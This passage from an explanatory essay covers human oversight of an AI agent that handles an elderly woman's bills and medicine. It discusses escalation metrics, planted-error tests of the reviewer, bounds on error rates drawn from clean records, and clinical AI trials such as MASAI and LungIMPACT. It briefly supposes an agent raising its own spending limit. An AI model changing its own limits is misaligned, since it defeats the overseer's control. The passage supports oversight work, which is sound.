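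Evidence should count only for the kind of decision that produced it. Under Bara's rules, an AI system that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however capable it is in general. A year of paying water bills correctly is therefore no reason to let the agent choose a roofer. Carol should also change one limit at a time. If she raised the payment limit and allowed new payees in the same week, she wouldn't know which change had caused a mistake.

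Narrowing should be much quicker. Bara would move a task down a level immediately after a critical error, or when the error rate has been too high for two cycles in a row. Any member of the team can do this without approval. Joan should have the same right, without having to prove that the agent was at fault. A new model, a new login or a change in Joan's health is also a good reason to narrow, since the old record may no longer apply.

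Bara's rule of moving a task to a lower level when the team lacks the capacity to check the work could backfire, because the lower levels require more human effort. If Carol is too busy to check a sample of payments, asking her to approve every one will only produce more careless approvals. The agent should instead do less, for example by paying only the regular bills until she has time.

Narrowing the agent's authority has to be routine because people otherwise put it off. If taking a task back means admitting she was wrong to hand it over, Carol has a reason to explain away the first bad payment and wait for a second. Bara points out that organizations under pressure tend to keep delegating more, and that the case for checking looks weakest when an AI system seems to be working well. Paying the bills herself one month in every six helps Carol because it makes taking work back ordinary.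 If she finds nothing wrong, she can simply return the task to the agent.

If autonomy is easy to remove and slow to restore, a few minor mistakes could leave Carol approving everything again, which would tire her. Each time she narrows the agent's role, she should therefore set a date to reconsider and limit the change to the decisions the mistake affected. For example, she can still let the agent book physiotherapy after it pays the wrong gas bill.

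### Decisions that no track record unlocks

A track record is evidence that an agent gets things right. It can't unlock decisions that stay with Joan for other reasons:

- accepting or refusing medical treatment, including the hip replacement;
- choosing where she lives;
- deciding what to say in a personal quarrel, such as the one with her sister;
- making a will, voting or signing an advance directive;
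- setting how much of her savings she is willing to lose;
- changing the agent's own limits.

Joan may choose to hand over some of these, such as replying to her sister, where the law allows it. Her permission would then justify letting the agent do it, even if it had never written such a letter before. The last item is on the list because a spending limit that the agent could raise itself wouldn't really restrict its spending.

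Moving all of Joan's savings in one transfer should also need a person, but for a different reason. A good enough record might in principle justify letting the agent do it, but Joan will make such transfers too rarely for the agent to build that record.

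## Testing whether the line is in the right place

Joan and Carol set their limits using old bank statements and their own judgment, so some of the limits will be wrong. They can start looking for the mistakes before the agent is allowed to act.

### Running the agent without letting it act

In shadow running, the agent works through its usual tasks but only records the actions it would take. For two months, Carol could keep paying Joan's bills herself and compare her decisions with the agent's log every Sunday. The agent can't lose any money this way, and each disagreement points to an error by the agent, an error by Carol or an unclear rule.

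*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's breast-screening AI read 9,266 cases from 12 London sites while people made all the decisions. The researchers had used scans from 2016 to set the threshold, the score above which the AI would call a woman back for more tests. On the new scans, from 2023, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy scans as well as before, so the problem was the threshold. No one acted on the AI's results, so they didn't lead to any unnecessary appointments.

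Shadow running can't show what an action would lead to. If the agent would have written to the gas company, nobody learns how the company would have replied. Carol also isn't answering the agent's prompts yet, so the log can't show how well she would review them. And two months may not include a hospital stay or a burst pipe.

### What to count

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong once the agent is acting.

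| Measure | What it counts | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Decisions the agent made that should have gone to a person | Whether the agent has too much freedom | They stay hidden unless someone checks what the agent did alone |
| Needless escalations | Questions the agent could have settled itself | Whether it wastes people's time | Carol's "yes" doesn't prove that the question was needless |
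| Reviewer's detection rate | The share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops | Whether the review works | Test errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Overrides that helped or harmed | Cases in which the reviewer changed the agent's decision, for better or worse | Whether her involvement improves the results | A low total can mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer |
| Time per decision | How long the reviewer spends on each case | Whether she could have read it | Quick answers may come from skill, and an average hides the spread |

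Suppose the agent handles 1,000 decisions, of which 20 should go to a person. It refers 15 of those 20, along with 45 that it could have handled. It has therefore missed 25% of the decisions it should have referred. The five it missed are only 0.5% of the 940 decisions it made alone, and a vendor would probably prefer to quote that figure. Carol won't find any of the five by reviewing the 60 questions she received. Randomly checking one in ten of the other 940 would find an average of only 0.5 missed escalations, so she should check all the large payments and a sample of the rest.

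The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of programs that tell patients how urgently they need care, reports that the programs underrated the urgency in 2% to 17% of cases. The study with the lowest rate limited its definition to harm, which may explain part of the difference. Carol should write down her definition first, and it should include payments that broke a rule but turned out fine, because the next one might not.

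An escalation is needless if no reasonable answer could have changed what the agent did. Asking about a roofer's new bank details is therefore worthwhile even if they turn out to be genuine. A question about Joan's hip is never needless, because the decision is hers.

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Each of these arrangements produces 10 overrides in 1,000 proposals:

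- **A good agent and a careful reviewer:** the agent makes 10 wrong proposals, and the reviewer stops all 10.
- **A poor agent and an inattentive reviewer:** the agent makes 100 wrong proposals, and the reviewer stops 10. The other 90 go through.

Utah's trial of an agent that renews prescriptions raises the same problem. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state is letting the agent, built by Doctronic, renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions, with doctors reviewing its first cases. According to TechTarget, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The remaining 9% could be the agent's mistakes or cases on which two doctors would also disagree, and some of the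 91% could be careless approvals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The result would be clearer if outside doctors decided the same cases without seeing the agent's answers.

Time per decision needs the same care in interpretation. If Carol spends five seconds on each of 19 ordinary bills and five minutes on a strange one, her average is about 20 seconds. That average makes her look hasty even though she spent most of her time on the bill that needed it.

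### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Carol's detection rate is hard to measure from real errors because nobody knows how many she missed, but a test program could measure it with planted errors. Over several months, the program could add 20 false payments to her Sunday lists, such as a doubled bill or a payee with one letter changed, and discard any she approves. If she stops 14, her detection rate is 70%.

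Twenty is a small sample, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. It may be more useful to know which kinds of error she misses. If she caught every doubled bill but missed every altered payee, the agent's software should check payees for her.

The planted errors should be rare and realistic. If one payment in five is false, Carol will read more carefully than usual, and the test will overstate how well she normally catches errors. She should know that the tests happen, but not when. The program should never plant an error in anything that could reach a pharmacy or a hospital.

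A good test result can become outdated. Bara warns that experienced staff catch an AI system's errors at first, but their detection rate "declines silently" over months of reduced practice. He infers this from research on automation in fields such as aviation and hasn't measured it in teams that use his framework. Repeating the test every six months would show whether Carol's detection rate is falling.

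### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has paid n bills without an error. If its true error rate is p and the bills are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

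p ≈ 3/n

The table shows how long Joan's household would take to collect the evidence at four utility bills a month.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at four a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | About 3 years |
| 0.5% | 600 | 12.5 years |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | About 310 years |
| 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6,250 years |

The electricity bill had a threshold of 98%, so 150 clean bills would be just enough to show that the agent meets it on average. The medicine order, with $20,000 at stake, had a threshold of 99.98%, so the agent would need 15,000 clean orders. No household can build a record long enough to rule out a one-in-100,000 disaster, such as a transfer that empties Joan's savings, but a limit enforced by the bank protects her from the first day.

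The 2% bound is an upper limit on the agent's error rate, and the true rate may be much lower. But a single error in the 150 bills would raise the bound to about 3.1%.

The bound also assumes that "clean" means no errors, but Carol can only report that she found none. If she catches 70% of errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × n), so 600 bills in which she finds no errors give a bound of about 0.7% instead of 0.5%. With the 13.6% detection rate of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment, the bound would be 3.7%.

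Utah's first review stage would give a bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the error rate if doctors found nothing wrong, but they disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals. Accounts also differ on what the 250 covers. Healthesystems describes it as the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose renewals doctors review afterward. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by a 10% sample. If the 250 are patients spread over 192 drugs, many of the drugs could have only one or two cases.

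### When old cases stop counting

The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent. If Joan's 150 bills came from five suppliers who never changed their layout, they may provide little evidence about a sixth supplier's bill. The steps of one long task are even weaker evidence because errors within a run are linked, as Lin and colleagues found. A hundred runs of ten steps should therefore count as 100 cases, not 1,000.

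A developer could collect 300,000 cases within weeks by pooling data from thousands of households. That would be much better evidence about rare errors than Joan could gather, provided the other households resemble hers. But if every copy of the agent would fall for a new kind of forged invoice, 300,000 payments made before the forgery appeared wouldn't reveal that shared weakness.

The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and a small change can matter. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, Google's AI would have called back 6.3% of women scanned on one model of X-ray machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model from the same manufacturer. A new version of the agent's own AI model is a bigger change and makes the old count even less reliable.

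Carol can keep a few hundred old bills and messages with the correct decisions attached, including every case that an earlier version got wrong, and test each new model on them before using it on Joan's account. The team behind a Swedish breast-screening trial planned a similar check, storing its scans so that researchers could test updated software against known outcomes. Old cases can mislead, as the threshold from 2016 did in London, so the new model should also spend a few weeks in shadow running.

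### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, MASAI, compared two ways of dividing work between an AI system and radiologists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial's AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists still made every decision about whether to call a woman back.

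Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI group or to standard reading. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The researchers decided in advance that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. After about 80,000 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

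The most important measure, the number of interval cancers, took longer to collect. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the woman's next one is due. It is the nearest thing in screening to a missed escalation, although some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan. The table combines the workload and detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026).

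| | AI score sets the number of readers | Two radiologists read every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

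Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, although ecancer reports that the AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lighter workload. The trial shows that the new division of work is acceptably safe by that standard, but does not prove that it prevents interval cancers.

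Finding more cancers also has a downside, because some in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group, although about half of the increase was in the more dangerous high-grade kind.

Moving the line further could mean letting the software clear low-scoring scans without a radiologist. In the safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, compared with 208 among the 2,875 that scored 10. If the software had cleared the scans that scored 1 to 7, it would have removed about two-thirds of the radiologists' remaining readings, and screening would have missed up to six more cancers. MASAI didn't test that division, and a trial that did still wouldn't settle how many missed cancers the saved time is worth.

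The benefit of AI depends on both the software and how people and AI share the work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which pools studies covering more than a million screenings, found that using AI to sort scans by risk reduced callbacks by 11% on average. When AI acted as an independent reader, the change ranged from 20% fewer callbacks to 90% more, depending partly on how the clinic settled disagreements between the AI and the radiologist.

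### A faster step that didn't help patients

A British trial called LungIMPACT had a less favorable result. AI checked chest X-rays at five hospital trusts, and on randomly chosen days it also moved abnormal-looking ones up the radiologists' queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, analyzed 93,326 X-rays and reported in March 2026 that reordering the queue made no significant difference to how soon patients had a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 without it.

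The AI sped up the step it was meant to. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, reports that the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients then waited just as long as before for a CT appointment and a clinic visit. Similarly, if Joan's agent notices within a minute that her doctor has changed a dose, but Carol reads its messages only on Sunday, Joan doesn't get the right tablets any sooner. The household should therefore measure how many days the right tablets take to arrive.

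Automating a task can also shift work to other people. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with AI, ordinary readings fell by 46%, but readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. Total reading time still fell by about a third, but a clinic short of the senior staff who settle disagreements might be worse off.

LungIMPACT also shows how long a harmful override can go unnoticed. In 53 patients with lung cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were flagged by both, though some of the missed cancers may have been harder to see. The AI disagreed with the radiologists on 30% of all X-rays, and experts found something to act on in only 24% of those disagreements, so following the AI every time wouldn't have been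 an easy solution.

### What carries over to agents that act

MASAI's method would work well for household agents. A company that sells them could let a random half of its customers' agents pay familiar suppliers up to $300 without asking, and the other half up to $150. It would decide beforehand how many extra wrong payments would be acceptable, then follow both groups for long enough to find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Joan's household has too few bills to run such a trial alone, so she would have to rely on the company to publish the results. The company should also report the worst losses separately, because a good average could hide a ruinous loss to one family.

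The finding that one radiologist can safely do the work of two on most scans generalizes less well. MASAI's software took no action itself, and at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial is good evidence for using a risk score to decide how much human attention a case gets, but not for removing human review entirely. Its radiologists were also mostly experienced, and all worked at one center with one type of X-ray machine and one AI system.

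The software also did the same task every time, on scans that nobody had altered to deceive it. Joan's agent does many kinds of task, its early actions affect later ones, and a fraudster can write to it. A single success rate across all its work would mean little, so Carol needs separate rates for bills, medicine orders and messages.

MASAI also had a cancer registry to confirm who had cancer. Carol can eventually find out whether a bill was correct, but no registry will show which care home was right for Joan. For that decision, Carol can check whether the agent stopped and asked, and compare its list of homes with the state's register to see which ones it left out. She can also ask Joan a few months later whether the choice felt like her own.
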